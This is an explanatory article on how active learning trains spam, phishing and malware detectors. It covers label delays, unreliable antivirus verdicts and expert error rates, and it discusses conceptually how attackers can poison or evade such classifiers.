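# Why active learning is exposed to adversaries in spam, phishing and malware detection

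## What is active learning, and how do spam, phishing and malware detectors use it?

Active learning is a way of training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into classes, here malicious and benign. The system chooses which unlabelled items people should label, then retrains on their answers. Ordinary training uses a random sample or whatever labelled examples are available. Active learning uses a formula to choose the items whose labels are predicted to improve the classifier most, so it should need fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.

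Active learning suits security because unlabelled data is much easier to get there than expert judgement. *ALADIN* (Stokes, Platt and colleagues, 2008), a report on an early system at Microsoft, counted up to 25 million firewall log entries on a single day in October 2006, and those logs held only a tenth of the company's outbound firewall traffic. No team of analysts can read that much. Malicious content also changes over time, which researchers call concept drift, so a detector needs new labels for as long as it runs. *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) argued that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep trying to evade and confuse classifiers, which creates a constant need for labels.

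### The loop, step by step

Suppose a mail provider has a few thousand labelled messages, a million unlabelled ones from the past day, and staff who can label 200. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, a widely used introduction to the field, describes the cycle that the provider would follow:

1. The provider trains a classifier on the labelled messages.
2. The classifier gives every message in the unlabelled pool a probability of being spam.
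3. A selection rule turns those probabilities into a ranking. (The literature also calls it an acquisition function or query strategy.) The top 200 messages go to reviewers, and 200 is the labelling budget.
4. The reviewers, whom theorists call the "oracle", mark each message as spam or legitimate.
5. The provider adds the 200 messages to the training data and trains again. The probabilities shift, so the next ranking differs from the last.

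Only the third step separates this from ordinary training with random samples. The cycle can build a classifier from almost no labelled data or keep a finished one up to date. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the second use in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, where a model is already working, new data arrive that differ from its training data, and active learning picks the new items worth labelling. Spam and malware detectors are mostly in that position.

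Selecting the top 200 all at once can produce redundant labels because, as Settles notes, the individually best items often contain overlapping information. One bulk mailing may put hundreds of near-identical messages at the top of the ranking, and labeling a second one adds little. Many systems therefore also require variety within each batch.

The mail provider in this example chooses from a stored pool, ranking a whole day's messages before it picks any. A system can also choose from a stream, looking at each item once, as it arrives, and deciding whether to send it for labelling. It often does this by comparing the classifier's uncertainty about the item with a fixed threshold. Streams suit devices with little memory. In a pool with a fixed budget, whether a message is reviewed depends on how it ranks against the day's other messages. With a fixed threshold, it depends on the message's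 own score, and the reviewers' workload rises and falls with the traffic.

### Three ways to measure uncertainty

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items whose class is least certain under the current classifier. Three formulas for measuring this uncertainty are widely used. In what follows, p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and p₂ is the probability of the second most likely. Message A has class probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and message B has 0.95 and 0.05.

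| Measure | Formula | Reviewers get the items with | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁ | the highest values | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | the lowest values | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | the highest values | 0.999 bits | 0.286 bits |

The entropy of message A is 0.52 × 0.943 + 0.48 × 1.059, where 0.943 and 1.059 are the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities 0.52 and 0.48. The entropy of message B is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322.

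All three measures rank message A ahead of message B for review. With two classes they always agree, because each depends only on how far the probability of spam is from 0.5. They can disagree when there are more classes, such as when a detector sorts malware into families. Suppose one file has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin ranks the first file higher because its top two classes are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy rank the second higher because its probability is spread more widely. Settles found that no measure consistently performed best in published comparisons.

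### Why labels near the boundary usually teach the most

A classifier's decision boundary is the line between its classes. With two classes, it is where each has a probability of 0.5. A simple detector might give 1,000 files a suspicion score, sort them by it, and then need only to find the cut-off above which files are malicious. A label for the middle file rules out half of the possible cut-offs. A label for the middle file of those that remain rules out half of the rest, so about ten labels are enough to find the cut-off. If files are chosen at random instead, most labels go to files whose class could already be inferred from earlier labels.

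Entropy expresses the same idea in numbers. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a reviewer's verdict on message A gives almost one bit of information, and a verdict on message B gives less than a third of a bit, because it confirms the prediction 95 times in 100. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, depend even more directly on items near the boundary. A support vector machine separates classes by the widest gap it can find, and only the items nearest the boundary determine where it lies.

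Settles's survey illustrates the gain from active learning with 400 artificial points in two clouds. A classifier trained on thirty randomly chosen points was 70% accurate, and one trained on thirty points chosen by uncertainty was 90% accurate. The example shows the idea but not the typical size of the gain, because the best straight line between the clouds is about 98% accurate, and thirty random labels would ordinarily come much closer to that than 70%. In a more informative example with real text, the task was to tell baseball articles from hockey articles in a set of 2,000. After thirty labels, accuracy averaged over ten runs was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random choice.

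The rule has exceptions that matter in security. A classifier can be confident and wrong, and a new kind of item may lie far from any boundary. Ziai (2019), in *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, had a similar problem with a rare attack, network scanning. The data contained 231 records of it and some 97,000 of normal traffic. The first training sample probably included too few scans. The classifier gave too little weight to the number of bytes the source had sent, and entropy selection kept choosing records that didn't correct the mistake.

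### Items, features and labels

For a spam filter, the item is a message. Its features, the measurements the classifier works on, typically include the message's words, links and sender address. The label is "spam" or "legitimate". Many labels come from users who press a "report spam" button, which Settles cites as an example of labels that cost almost nothing. Analysts at the mail provider can decide doubtful cases.

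A phishing detector judges whether a web page imitates a bank, a shop or a login screen to steal passwords. Features can come from the page's address, its code or a screenshot. Labels come from user reports, analysts and blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses already judged malicious. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a commercial detector that combines several models, each examining a different aspect of the page's image, and sends the pages it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Sending those pages to analysts covers the selection and labelling steps of the active learning loop, whether or not the vendor uses that term.

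A malware detector classifies program files. Some features come from the file on disk, such as byte patterns, readable text and the system functions it calls. Others come from running the program on an isolated machine and recording which files it changes and which servers it contacts. Few users can tell whether a program is malicious, so user reports help less here. Detector builders often run a file past dozens of antivirus engines and call it malicious if enough of them flag it. This antivirus consensus label is easy to get, but it combines the output of other detectors, so it isn't an independent finding. For a firmer answer, an analyst has to take the program apart.

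Labels from user reports, blocklists and antivirus verdicts cover whatever other people or programs happened to flag, whether or not those labels would improve the classifier. Active learning is used mainly to choose which examples analysts spend their time labeling.

### Early uses in security

Researchers applied active learning to network security before most of the work on spam and malware. In *Using Active Learning in Intrusion Detection* (2004), Almgren and Jonsson objected that an expert had to write a rule by hand for every new attack, which was expensive, slow and hard to adapt to a particular site. They trained a support vector machine and had the expert label the connections nearest its boundary. In *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2009), Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues applied the same kind of selection to anomaly detection, which had usually been done without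 labels.

ALADIN, a 2008 Microsoft system by Stokes and colleagues, addressed the blind spot for unfamiliar attacks. Half of the items it selected for the analyst to label had a small margin between their two most likely classes. The other half fitted their most likely class badly, so they might belong to a class nobody had named yet. On 100,000 records from a 1999 benchmark, the system started with ten random labels covering three kinds of traffic and received 100 more in each round. After four rounds it had found 18 of the 20 kinds present, while a support vector machine using uncertainty sampling alone found six.

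ALADIN could find a class of attack and still fail to recognise other examples of it. After 1,000 labels, its overall error had fallen to about 3%, but it still classed as normal all 1,973 unlabelled connections from an attack called "back". On Microsoft's logs, which averaged 13 million events a day, the system found a trojan that the company's rule-based detector had missed. We can infer little from this one find about how much else went undetected.

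The find does show a second benefit of human labelling, which is that a reviewer can recognise when an item belongs to no known class. Some such items are zero-day threats, attacks that defenders have not seen before. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, also points out this benefit.

### Terms for the attacks

Evasion means altering a malicious item, but not the training data, so that an already trained classifier lets it through. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples the detector marked as uncertain and identified 100 evasion attempts. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than mathematical optimisation.

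Poisoning means placing items in the training data so that a classifier trained on them misbehaves. NIST traces the first poisoning attacks to cybersecurity, where they targeted systems that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and spam filters in 2008.

In clean-label poisoning, the planted items carry their correct labels, so the attacker needs no influence over the reviewer, and a reviewer who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

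A backdoor is a learned flaw that makes a classifier assign the attacker's chosen class to any item containing a certain pattern, while classifying other items as usual. The attacker must first get the pattern into the training data and later add it to the item that should evade detection. Backdoors can also be clean-label. In the image attacks that Zhi and colleagues study, a person labels each picture correctly, and the classifier learns to associate a faint added pattern with that label.

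### What the standard method takes for granted

Active learning in its textbook form rests on three assumptions, which are easy to grant when the items are articles about baseball.

One assumption in active learning is that the pool is a sample of real data that nobody has manipulated. Settles points out that items drawn from real data are sensible ones to ask a reviewer about, even if their distribution is unknown. But anyone can send an email or put up a web page, so spammers and phishers write part of the data from which the detector chooses. They may also be able to affect which items look uncertain, and therefore which items reviewers spend time on.

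Another assumption is that the reviewer labels items correctly. Settles lists this as a usual assumption in the research, and Ziai states that the intrusion experiments assume the labels are trustworthy. Uncertainty sampling makes this assumption less safe even without an attacker, because some items are hard for both people and classifiers. A reviewer may therefore mislabel selected items more often than items in a random sample.

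The last is that labels arrive in time. In the benchmark experiments of Stokes and colleagues and of Ziai, the dataset already contained the labels, so every request for one succeeded at once. A working detector has to wait for a user to complain, a blocklist to update or an analyst to finish. During that label delay, it keeps classifying new items using what it learned from old ones.

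## Why do these detectors keep needing new labels, and why are accurate ones scarce?

Malware keeps changing to get past detectors, as Aonzo, Han and colleagues point out in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023). Labels from last year therefore don't describe the newest malware. A speech or handwriting classifier can run for a long time on its original labels, because pronunciations and the shapes of letters stay fairly stable over the years.

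Attackers profit when a classifier lets their content through, so they keep altering it until it passes. Each alteration makes the new content less like the labelled examples, so the old labels become less useful. Miller and colleagues based their 2014 argument for active learning on this kind of change.

The argument supports the need for new labels better than the need for active learning, because random samples, user reports and antivirus verdicts also supply new labels steadily. A defender needs active learning only if those sources are too slow or too unreliable, and if a modest number of well-chosen reviews each day noticeably improves detection. Miller and colleagues also noted that active learning rests on extra assumptions that attackers can exploit, and that it amplifies some weaknesses that ordinary classifiers already have.

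### Drift that happens and drift that somebody causes

Some concept drift is not caused by attackers. Software companies release new versions, banks redesign their login pages, and shops send different mail in December. These changes harm a detector's accuracy more or less at random, because nobody is aiming at its weak points.

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research on developers who submit early versions of their malware to public scanning services, read the verdicts and modify the code until no engine flags it. If the defender then retrains on the new version, the developer can repeat the process.

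*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) divides malware drift into two kinds according to what has changed. In the first, new families appear or the mix of families shifts. In the second, a known family changes through new variants or disguised code, which can lead a detector to miss it. Either kind can be deliberate, and both create more labelling work for analysts. A new family may also require the defender to add a class to the classifier before labels for that family are useful.

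It is hard to tell from real data whether detectors go stale because attackers adapt or for unrelated reasons. Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2024) found in *ActDroid* that Android malware detectors relying on the system functions an app's code calls went stale much faster than those relying on the permissions the app requests. They attribute this partly to attackers responding to defences and partly to Android adding and removing functions. Their accuracy figures can't show how much each contributed.

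Saul and colleagues recently measured this decay for Windows malware. They trained a standard classifier on samples from up to September 2019, using decision trees and features of the file on disk, and tested it on each of the next 12 months without retraining. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year. The classifier wrongly flagged only about one benign file in 1,000 on average, so nearly all of the fall probably came from missed malware. If so, the detection rate dropped from about 95% to about 83%, and the share of malware it missed more than tripled.

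Those samples are six or seven years old. The rate of decay also depends heavily on what the detector measures. Saul and colleagues' own system, which also uses evidence of what each program does when it runs, scored 0.975 at both the start and the end of the same year, again without retraining. Malware writers can easily disguise a file, but it is much harder to change its behaviour and still do the damage they want. Better features can therefore reduce the need for new labels, at least on this one dataset.

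### Too many items, too few people

Saul and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure of 4.5 million new malware files blocked every day in 2025. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* reports that its Safe Browsing service checks more than 10 billion addresses and files a day and shows users over 3 million warnings. Machines make nearly all of these decisions, so neither figure measures how many items need human review.

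A rough calculation shows why people couldn't take over. According to Aonzo and colleagues, a typical antivirus company collects more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day. The malware experts in their experiment took an average of 29 minutes for 20 files, or 87 seconds each. At that speed, one day's programs would take about 8,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 1,000 analysts. They also mention evidence that professionals often decide in under 30 seconds, which would reduce the number to about 365, still more than most companies could spare.

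What a label costs, and what can go wrong with it, depends on the kind of content.

| | Spam | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can label it | Any recipient | Alert recipients, and staff who inspect the page | Analysts, or antivirus engines in their place |
| What the label waits for | A recipient reads the message and reports it | Somebody reports the message, then a crawler or analyst reaches the page | Somebody submits the file, then engines or an analyst examine it |
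| Cost of one label | Almost nothing | Little for a report, more for a check of the page | Little for a scan, expert time for an analysis |
| Typical mistake | Users report legitimate mail that they no longer want | The page shows harmless content to whoever checks it | Engines miss new malware, and people suspect benign files |

User reports are easy to collect, but turning them into labels takes work. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, studied phishing against a large financial company whose users had forwarded 68,502 suspicious emails in one month. Only about 4% contained the address of the final phishing page, and the rest led there through redirects. For most reported emails, someone therefore still has to follow the redirects to find the page before labeling it.

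Published prices for security labels are hard to find. Shu, Xia and colleagues (2022) use a figure from software engineering in *Reducing the Cost of Training Security Classifier (via Optimized Semi-Supervised Learning)*. Sorting the reported issues of 50 software projects into bugs and non-bugs would cost $320,000 and take 39,000 hours, or about $8 an hour. That is too little to hire a malware analyst. Crowd workers might accept it, but Shu and colleagues warn that people without security knowledge can hardly guarantee a correct label. *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts* (2018), published by the French cybersecurity agency, also attributes the high cost of labeling to the need for expertise.

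### How long a phishing campaign lasts

Oest and colleagues timed phishing attacks directly, using the web logs of a company that phishers imitated. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real website, or send the victim there afterwards, so the company's logs record the visits. The study covered a year of this traffic, from October 2018 to September 2019, with 404,628 phishing addresses and 4.8 million victim visits. The method detected about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company.

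On average, 21 hours passed between the first and last victim's visit to a phishing page. The page appeared in a list of known phishing sites just under nine hours after the first visit. By then, almost 63% of the people whose accounts attackers later misused had visited it. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full strength, but two hours after detection, phishing attacks were already less than half as effective as before.

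Newer estimates of how long malicious sites last are mostly shorter. Google said in May 2025 that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, found average uptimes of about an hour. Its researchers reported 768 phishing domains to the registrars, the companies that sell domain names, and compared them with domains they did not report. The reports made little difference, and the researchers suspect that registrars were already receiving the same warnings from abuse feeds or other people.

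Two other studies from 2025 seem to contradict these findings, in large part because they measured different things. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that detection takes weeks, but it measured from the day the domain was registered, so its figure includes any time the domain stood idle before the first victim arrived. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, which used scam texts forwarded by phone users, found domains that lasted for months. The scammers in that study re-registered lapsed domains and kept using them.

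| Source | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Existence of a malicious site | Under 10 minutes on average |
| *INFERMAL* | Uptime of a phishing domain | 61 minutes on average if unreported, 70 if reported |
| Oest and colleagues | First victim's visit to detection | Just under 9 hours on average |
| Oest and colleagues | First victim's visit to last victim's visit | 21 hours on average |
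| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Registration to detection | Median of 16 days for domains registered by attackers, 86 for hijacked ones |
| *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* | Lifetime of a domain used in text-message scams | Median of 118 days |

The time between the first victim and the last matters most for a detector that learns from labels. The table's only direct measurement of this time comes from Oest and colleagues and covers one brand in 2018 and 2019. Shorter site lifetimes since then suggest that it may have shrunk, but a campaign can outlive any one site if the attacker moves it to a new address.

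### Malware verdicts that change

A malware detector can get quick labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans a submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines. But the engines' verdicts conflict with one another and change over time.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked those verdicts in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files, all first submitted on August 31, 2018, every day for more than a year. About half the files had at least one "malicious" verdict on the first day. More than half of all verdict changes were glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and soon switched it back. Only 9% of the files had no change of verdict from any engine during that time.

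Waiting didn't reliably stabilize the verdicts, but dropping the most changeable engines did. With only the five steadiest engines, 88% of files had stable verdicts from the first day. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, because an engine that called every file benign would never change a verdict.

An antivirus consensus label is usually steadier than the verdicts behind it, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Zhu and colleagues found that counting votes against a threshold stabilises labels if the threshold is sensible. They also found that some groups of engines are strongly correlated, so ten votes may amount to far fewer than ten independent opinions. Of the 115 research papers they surveyed, 104 used a single snapshot of the verdicts, and 50 treated a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it. Researchers who waited for verdicts to settle allowed anything from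 ten days to more than two years. Waiting two years is possible in research on archived files but not for a working detector.

This also affects how accurate detectors appear in published tests. *Back to the Future* (2015), a study of 1.1 million program files, pointed out that researchers often train on antivirus verdicts issued after the test files appeared. By then, antivirus companies have had time to correct their mistakes, so the classifier benefits from corrections that no real detector could have had. The study's remedy is to train only on labels that already existed when the test files appeared.

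### How often the experts are wrong

Expert analysis is supposed to settle the doubtful cases. To test how well it does, Aonzo and colleagues built an online game in which 38 experts and 72 novices judged the same 20 files, 11 malicious and nine benign. Players saw a blank report and lost points for each set of facts they revealed, such as the program's network traffic or the files it changed. They had an hour for the whole game.

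Experts classified an average of 16.1 of the 20 files correctly, or 80%, and novices 13.7. Guessing would average ten. Nobody got all 20 right, and the five experts with more than ten years' experience each made two or three mistakes. On average, experts misclassified 1.7 of the malicious files and 2.3 of the benign ones, or about 15% and 26%, but the difference between malicious and benign files was statistically significant only for novices. It is harder to be confident that a file is benign, because the analyst has to rule out every sign of malice.

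Antivirus verdicts influenced the players too. The study included a harmless disk-space tool that five engines had flagged. Among players who looked at those verdicts, 82% of experts but only about a third of novices still judged the tool correctly. Human reviewers, especially inexperienced ones, are therefore not always independent of the engines they are meant to check.

The 20% error rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary analysis work, because the game discouraged players from reading the full report and the researchers had deliberately included hard files. The variation between files is more informative than the average. For half of the files, more than 90% of the experts were right, but for three files, over 60% were wrong.

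Uncertainty sampling would make such errors more common if people and classifiers struggled with the same files, but they may not. Aonzo and colleagues found that the experts relied mostly on a program's behaviour, while two machine-learning classifiers often relied on features of the file itself. A file that confuses the classifier could therefore be easy for an analyst to classify. Aonzo and colleagues are more pessimistic about retraining, because it depends on analysts labelling files accurately, which they call "often unrealistic".

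### What a 40-day delay does to a detector

Muzaffar and colleagues measured the effect of late labels alone. They fed a detector 62,000 benign and 62,000 malicious Android apps from December 2018 to April 2021, in order of release. They tested the detector on each app before training it on that app.

In one version of the experiment, the correct label arrived at once, as most earlier studies had assumed. In another, the label arrived only when VirusTotal had a report on the app, an average of 40 days after release. Malware collections don't record release dates, so the researchers could measure that delay only for benign apps and assumed it was the same for malware. If people submit suspicious apps sooner than harmless ones, the true delay for malware is shorter.

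Another version kept the delay and added active learning. It obtained labels only for apps that the detector classified with less than 80% confidence, and it retrained the detector from scratch whenever a statistical test indicated drift. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for three of the nine feature sets.

| Features | Instant labels | Delayed labels | Delayed labels with active learning | Labels requested |
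|---|---|---|---|---|
| System functions in the app's code | 97.1% | 78.3% | 96.0% | 34% |
| Permissions | 92.8% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 31% |
| Permissions and functions called while running | 94.7% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 25% |

Label delay cut the best accuracy from 97% to 91%, tripling the errors. It also changed which features worked best, so a team that tuned its detector on instant labels could easily pick the wrong design. When the detector used system functions as features, much of the added error came from false alarms. The share of flagged apps that were malicious fell from 96% to 72%, while the detection rate fell from 98% to a little over 90%.

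The recovery with active learning is striking, but it isn't clear that choosing the right items produced it. The detector received its labels no sooner than the one in the plain delayed version, but unlike that one, it could discard what it had learned from old apps. On one set of features it did slightly better than with instant labels, though the difference was small enough to be noise. Muzaffar and colleagues argue that fresh training alone would have made accuracy fall and recover in a regular pattern, which they did not see. A more convincing test would give the same fresh training to a detector that picked its items at random.

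The saving in labels is real, although the study didn't need it, because VirusTotal allowed 500 free requests a day and the dataset had no more than about 400 new apps on most days. Cutting requests by two thirds or more would matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of thousands of suspicious files a day.

### The harm done before a label can help

Suppose a campaign reaches victims at a steady rate for T hours. The first reliable label arrives D hours after the start, and the detector retrains R hours after that. Retraining on the campaign can't protect anyone before hour D + R, so the share of the harm it can't prevent is (D + R) / T, or all of it if D + R is longer than T.

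In the averages from Oest and colleagues, a campaign lasts 21 hours and 10 minutes (T), and its label arrives after 8 hours and 44 minutes (D). If victims arrived at a steady rate, a detector that retrained the moment the label arrived would be too late for 41% of them. The measured share was almost 63%, because victims arrive faster at the beginning. If the detector retrains once a day, a label waits 12 hours on average for the next retraining, which leaves only 26 minutes of the campaign. Almost half of all labels would take effect after the campaign had ended.

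Faster labelling isn't enough if the rest of the system is slow. Google's browser used to keep a list of dangerous sites on the user's device and update it every 30 to 60 minutes. If every malicious site lasted exactly ten minutes and Google identified each one the instant it appeared, only one in three would still be up at the next update with 30-minute updates, and one in six with hourly updates. Google cited the short lifetimes of malicious sites when it introduced real-time checks.

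A late label is still useful. Attackers often work from ready-made phishing kits, so a label from Monday's campaign may help the detector recognise Tuesday's. It can also limit the damage from Monday's, because fraudulent transactions came an average of five days after the victim's visit, which gave the company some time to secure accounts. The largest campaigns also weren't short. The top 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and some of them stayed online for as long as nine months. There was plenty of time to label those attacks, which succeeded by getting around the defences in other ways.

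Even so, attackers can exploit the delay without accessing the training data or deceiving reviewers. If labels take two days to reach the detector and the attacker changes the content every day, the detector always learns from examples that are at least one version out of date. This is true even if every label is correct and the attacker sent every item in the pool only to reach a victim.

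## How much difference do a few expert labels make?

A good reviewer can label a malicious file on the day it appears, while antivirus engines may take weeks to recognise it. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured how much this head start improves a detector. They used 1.1 million distinct program files, about 1% of submissions to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, and trained the first detector on the files from 2012. Each week from January 2013, the detector classified the new files, reviewers labelled a limited number of them, and the detector was retrained.

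The researchers simulated the expert reviews instead of using analysts. They labeled a file malicious if at least four of 32 antivirus engines flagged it. They had doubtful files rescanned in early 2015, eight months after the collection ended, so that vendors had time to update their engines. Whenever the detector selected a file for review, the researchers supplied its label. In some runs they added random errors to imitate reviewers' mistakes.

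| Reviews per day | Quality of the reviews | Detection rate at a 0.5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% |
| 10 | Always right | 77% |
| 80 | Always right | 89% |
| 80 | Recognise 90% of malware, wrongly flag 5% of benign files | 82% |

Eighty correct reviews a day cut the share of missed malware from 28% to 11%. The first ten gave the largest benefit per review, and the benefit levelled off at around 80, where the detector did almost as well as one trained on the correct label for every file. Experts in the study by Aonzo and colleagues averaged 87 seconds a file, and at that speed 80 reviews would take one person about two hours.

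The small dataset understates how much reviewing a large company would have to do. It contained roughly 1,200 new files a day, so reviewers saw about one in 15. The antivirus company McAfee received 300,000 files a day at the time, and reviewing the same share would mean 20,000 reviews a day. Miller and colleagues accept that more data may require more reviews but point out that a company could train on a random subset. Most new files would then have no chance of being reviewed.

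Perfect reviewers had added 17 points, but the fallible ones added only 10. Real reviewers may do worse than these simulated ones. The experts that Aonzo and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about 26% of the benign files in a deliberately hard set. Their mistakes also clustered on a few files, whereas the simulated mistakes were random, and a detector can average out random errors more easily than the same error repeated about one kind of file.

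### How the system labelled its training data

Reviewers supplied only a small part of the labels. Each week the system of Miller and colleagues assigned a label to every file in its training data, in this order:

1. If antivirus engines agree that a file is malicious, the system labels it malicious. The researchers trusted these verdicts because engines seldom withdraw them. Among files with several scans, 29.6% gained at least five "malicious" verdicts between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many.
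2. The current detector scores the files that the engines did not detect. Any file above a high threshold also gets the label "malicious", without a human check. This is a pseudo-label.
3. The files with the highest scores below that threshold go to reviewers until the budget runs out. The researchers call this selection rule "maliciousness".
4. Every remaining file gets the label "benign".
5. The system retrains, giving ten times the usual weight to files that a reviewer marked as benign. The detector had considered most of these files suspicious, and a single example with ordinary weight would hardly have changed that.

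The fourth step explains the third. Unreviewed files are labeled benign by default, so a "benign" verdict doesn't change a file's label. Only a "malicious" verdict corrects a mistake, so reviews are most useful for files likely to receive that verdict. Uncertainty sampling instead selects the files nearest the decision boundary.

With the same 80 reviews a day, uncertainty sampling detected 17 percentage points less malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate than the first three steps combined, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the selection rule alone. Miller and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that also sent reviewers more malicious files than uncertainty sampling would, but the detectors in those studies performed no better or slightly worse as a result.

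### What the benign default offers an attacker

Miller and colleagues did not test an attack on the fourth step, so its risks have to be inferred from the design. Textbook active learning leaves unselected files out of the training data, but this design adds them as examples of harmless software. A malicious file that no engine detects and that scores too low to be reviewed therefore trains the next detector to treat similar files as safe, without the attacker having to deceive anyone or change a label. Similar files will then get lower scores, which makes them less likely to reach a reviewer the following week.

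The training settings amplify the effect of mislabelling malware as benign. To keep false alarms rare, the researchers penalised an error on a file labelled benign about 33 times as heavily as an error on a file labelled malicious. If all the files had identical features, it would take roughly 33 correctly labelled pieces of malware to balance one mislabelled as benign.

The default was usually right. About 68,000 files had no detections when they first appeared, and 90% of them were benign according to the answer key. Nearly 7,000 were malicious, and with 80 reviews a day, the detector caught 44% of these at an overall false-positive rate of 1%.

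Eighty reviews may also have covered an unusually large share of the doubtful files. Over the whole study, 68,000 files is about 75 to 125 a day. If the first step removed every file with even one detection, reviewers could have seen most of the rest, which would help explain why further reviews added so little. A company with thousands of undetected files a day would depend on the default much more.

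A wrong label needn't be permanent, because the system assigns labels afresh at every retraining. Once the engines detect a file, the next retraining labels it malicious. But VirusTotal scanned files when somebody submitted them, not on a regular schedule, so a correction could wait until the file turned up again. By then, an attacker could already have benefited from the mistake and moved on to a new version.

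Google's reviewers of harmful advertisements also checked items that the detector scored as safe. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes the system Google used against phishing, malware, counterfeit goods and false claims. The system sorted advertisements into bins by score and sent some from every bin to reviewers, favouring those that many people would see. The middle bins gave the most useful training examples, and the high bins contained bad advertisements that the system had not yet blocked. Sampling from all the bins also let Google estimate how many bad advertisements the system missed. This approach increased the reviewers' effective impact by 50% compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose.

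Google paid for trained reviewers because crowd workers' labels weren't good enough, and more senior experts rechecked a sample of the reviewers' decisions. When a new type of bad advertisement appeared, uncertainty sampling often produced a usable classifier from a few dozen labels. Sculley and colleagues don't report how many reviewers Google employed or how much additional reviews helped, so their account can't confirm the gains that Miller and colleagues simulated.

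### Labels from the future

Without reviews, the detector achieved 72%, but it would have appeared to achieve 91% if the researchers had trained it on later verdicts. *Back to the Future*, an earlier version of the same paper, warned against this common practice. If the engines call a malicious file harmless until week 10, a detector running in week 2 could only have learned that the file was harmless. A researcher who downloads the verdicts a year later would instead train the week 2 detector to treat the file as malicious.

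The remedy is to train only on labels available at the time, which Miller and colleagues call "temporal label consistency". When they put the files in date order but trained on labels that only became available later, the detector scored 91%, only a point below its score in a test that ignored dates altogether, so ordering the files by date isn't enough.

To see how much getting labels sooner would help, they repeated the test without reviewers and revealed the answer key after a fixed delay. These results are slightly higher than the ones above because they are measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

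| When the correct training label arrives | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Whenever the engines happen to provide it | 76% |
| Four weeks after the file appears | 80% |
| One week after the file appears | 84% |
| At once | 92% |

Perfect labels after a week would close only half the gap between a realistic test and an inflated one. The other half depends on the information the detector has during the first week, when engines are most likely to be wrong. Actual rescans would help less than the table suggests, because engines can miss malware for much longer than one or four weeks. Frequent retraining couldn't make up for missing labels either, and its benefit began to shrink at intervals of about two weeks.

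The reviewers' 89% comes close to the inflated 91% because a simulated reviewer reveals the same late verdicts, only for fewer files. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing today what the engines will conclude months from now. A human analyst might know less than that, or might recognise malware that the engines never did, which this experiment counted as benign.

### Fifty labels a month

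Research since then has concentrated on Android apps and on much smaller budgets. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) tested budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month, where 50 was about 1% of a month's apps. They used the APIGraph collection, which has apps from 2012 to 2018, and a sample of apps from 2019 to 2021 from the AndroZoo archive. About 90% of the apps in each collection were benign. They simulated the analysts' labels using later VirusTotal results, and tested each month's detector on the next month's apps.

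The detector learns to place similar apps close together. Malware from one family should form a tight group, different malware families should lie fairly near one another, and benign apps should be far from all of them. To choose apps for review, the detector compares its prediction for each new app with the known labels of the app's nearest neighbours. If it predicts that an app is benign but the app lies among malware, the app gets a high uncertainty score, even if the classifier is confident.

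The ransomware family Mecor shows why that helps. In June 2014 it made up 47% of the malware that the new detector missed. A support vector machine with ordinary uncertainty sampling also missed every Mecor app. The new rule selected some Mecor apps for review, and the new detector's F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. Uncertainty sampling never selected any, so reviewers had no chance to identify the family, and the support vector machine did poorly for the rest of the year.

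With 200 labels a month on APIGraph, the new detector missed 9% of malware, against 14% for the best earlier method and 38% for a classifier that was never retrained. Chen and colleagues also report that their detector needed one-eighth as many labels to reach an F1 score of 89%, using 50 a month where the best earlier method, a support vector machine, needed 400. With 50 labels each, though, the difference in score was small, because the support vector machine already reached 87.7%.

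*The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious problem, which is that between 10% and 40% of the test apps had exactly the same features as an app in the training data. A detector could therefore get them right by memorizing the training data. Liu and colleagues reran the experiments and scored only the remaining apps. On the AndroZoo sample with 50 labels a month, the F1 score fell from 79% to 57%, and the lead over the best earlier method shrank from 16 points to less than three. The detection rate fell from 70% to 44%.

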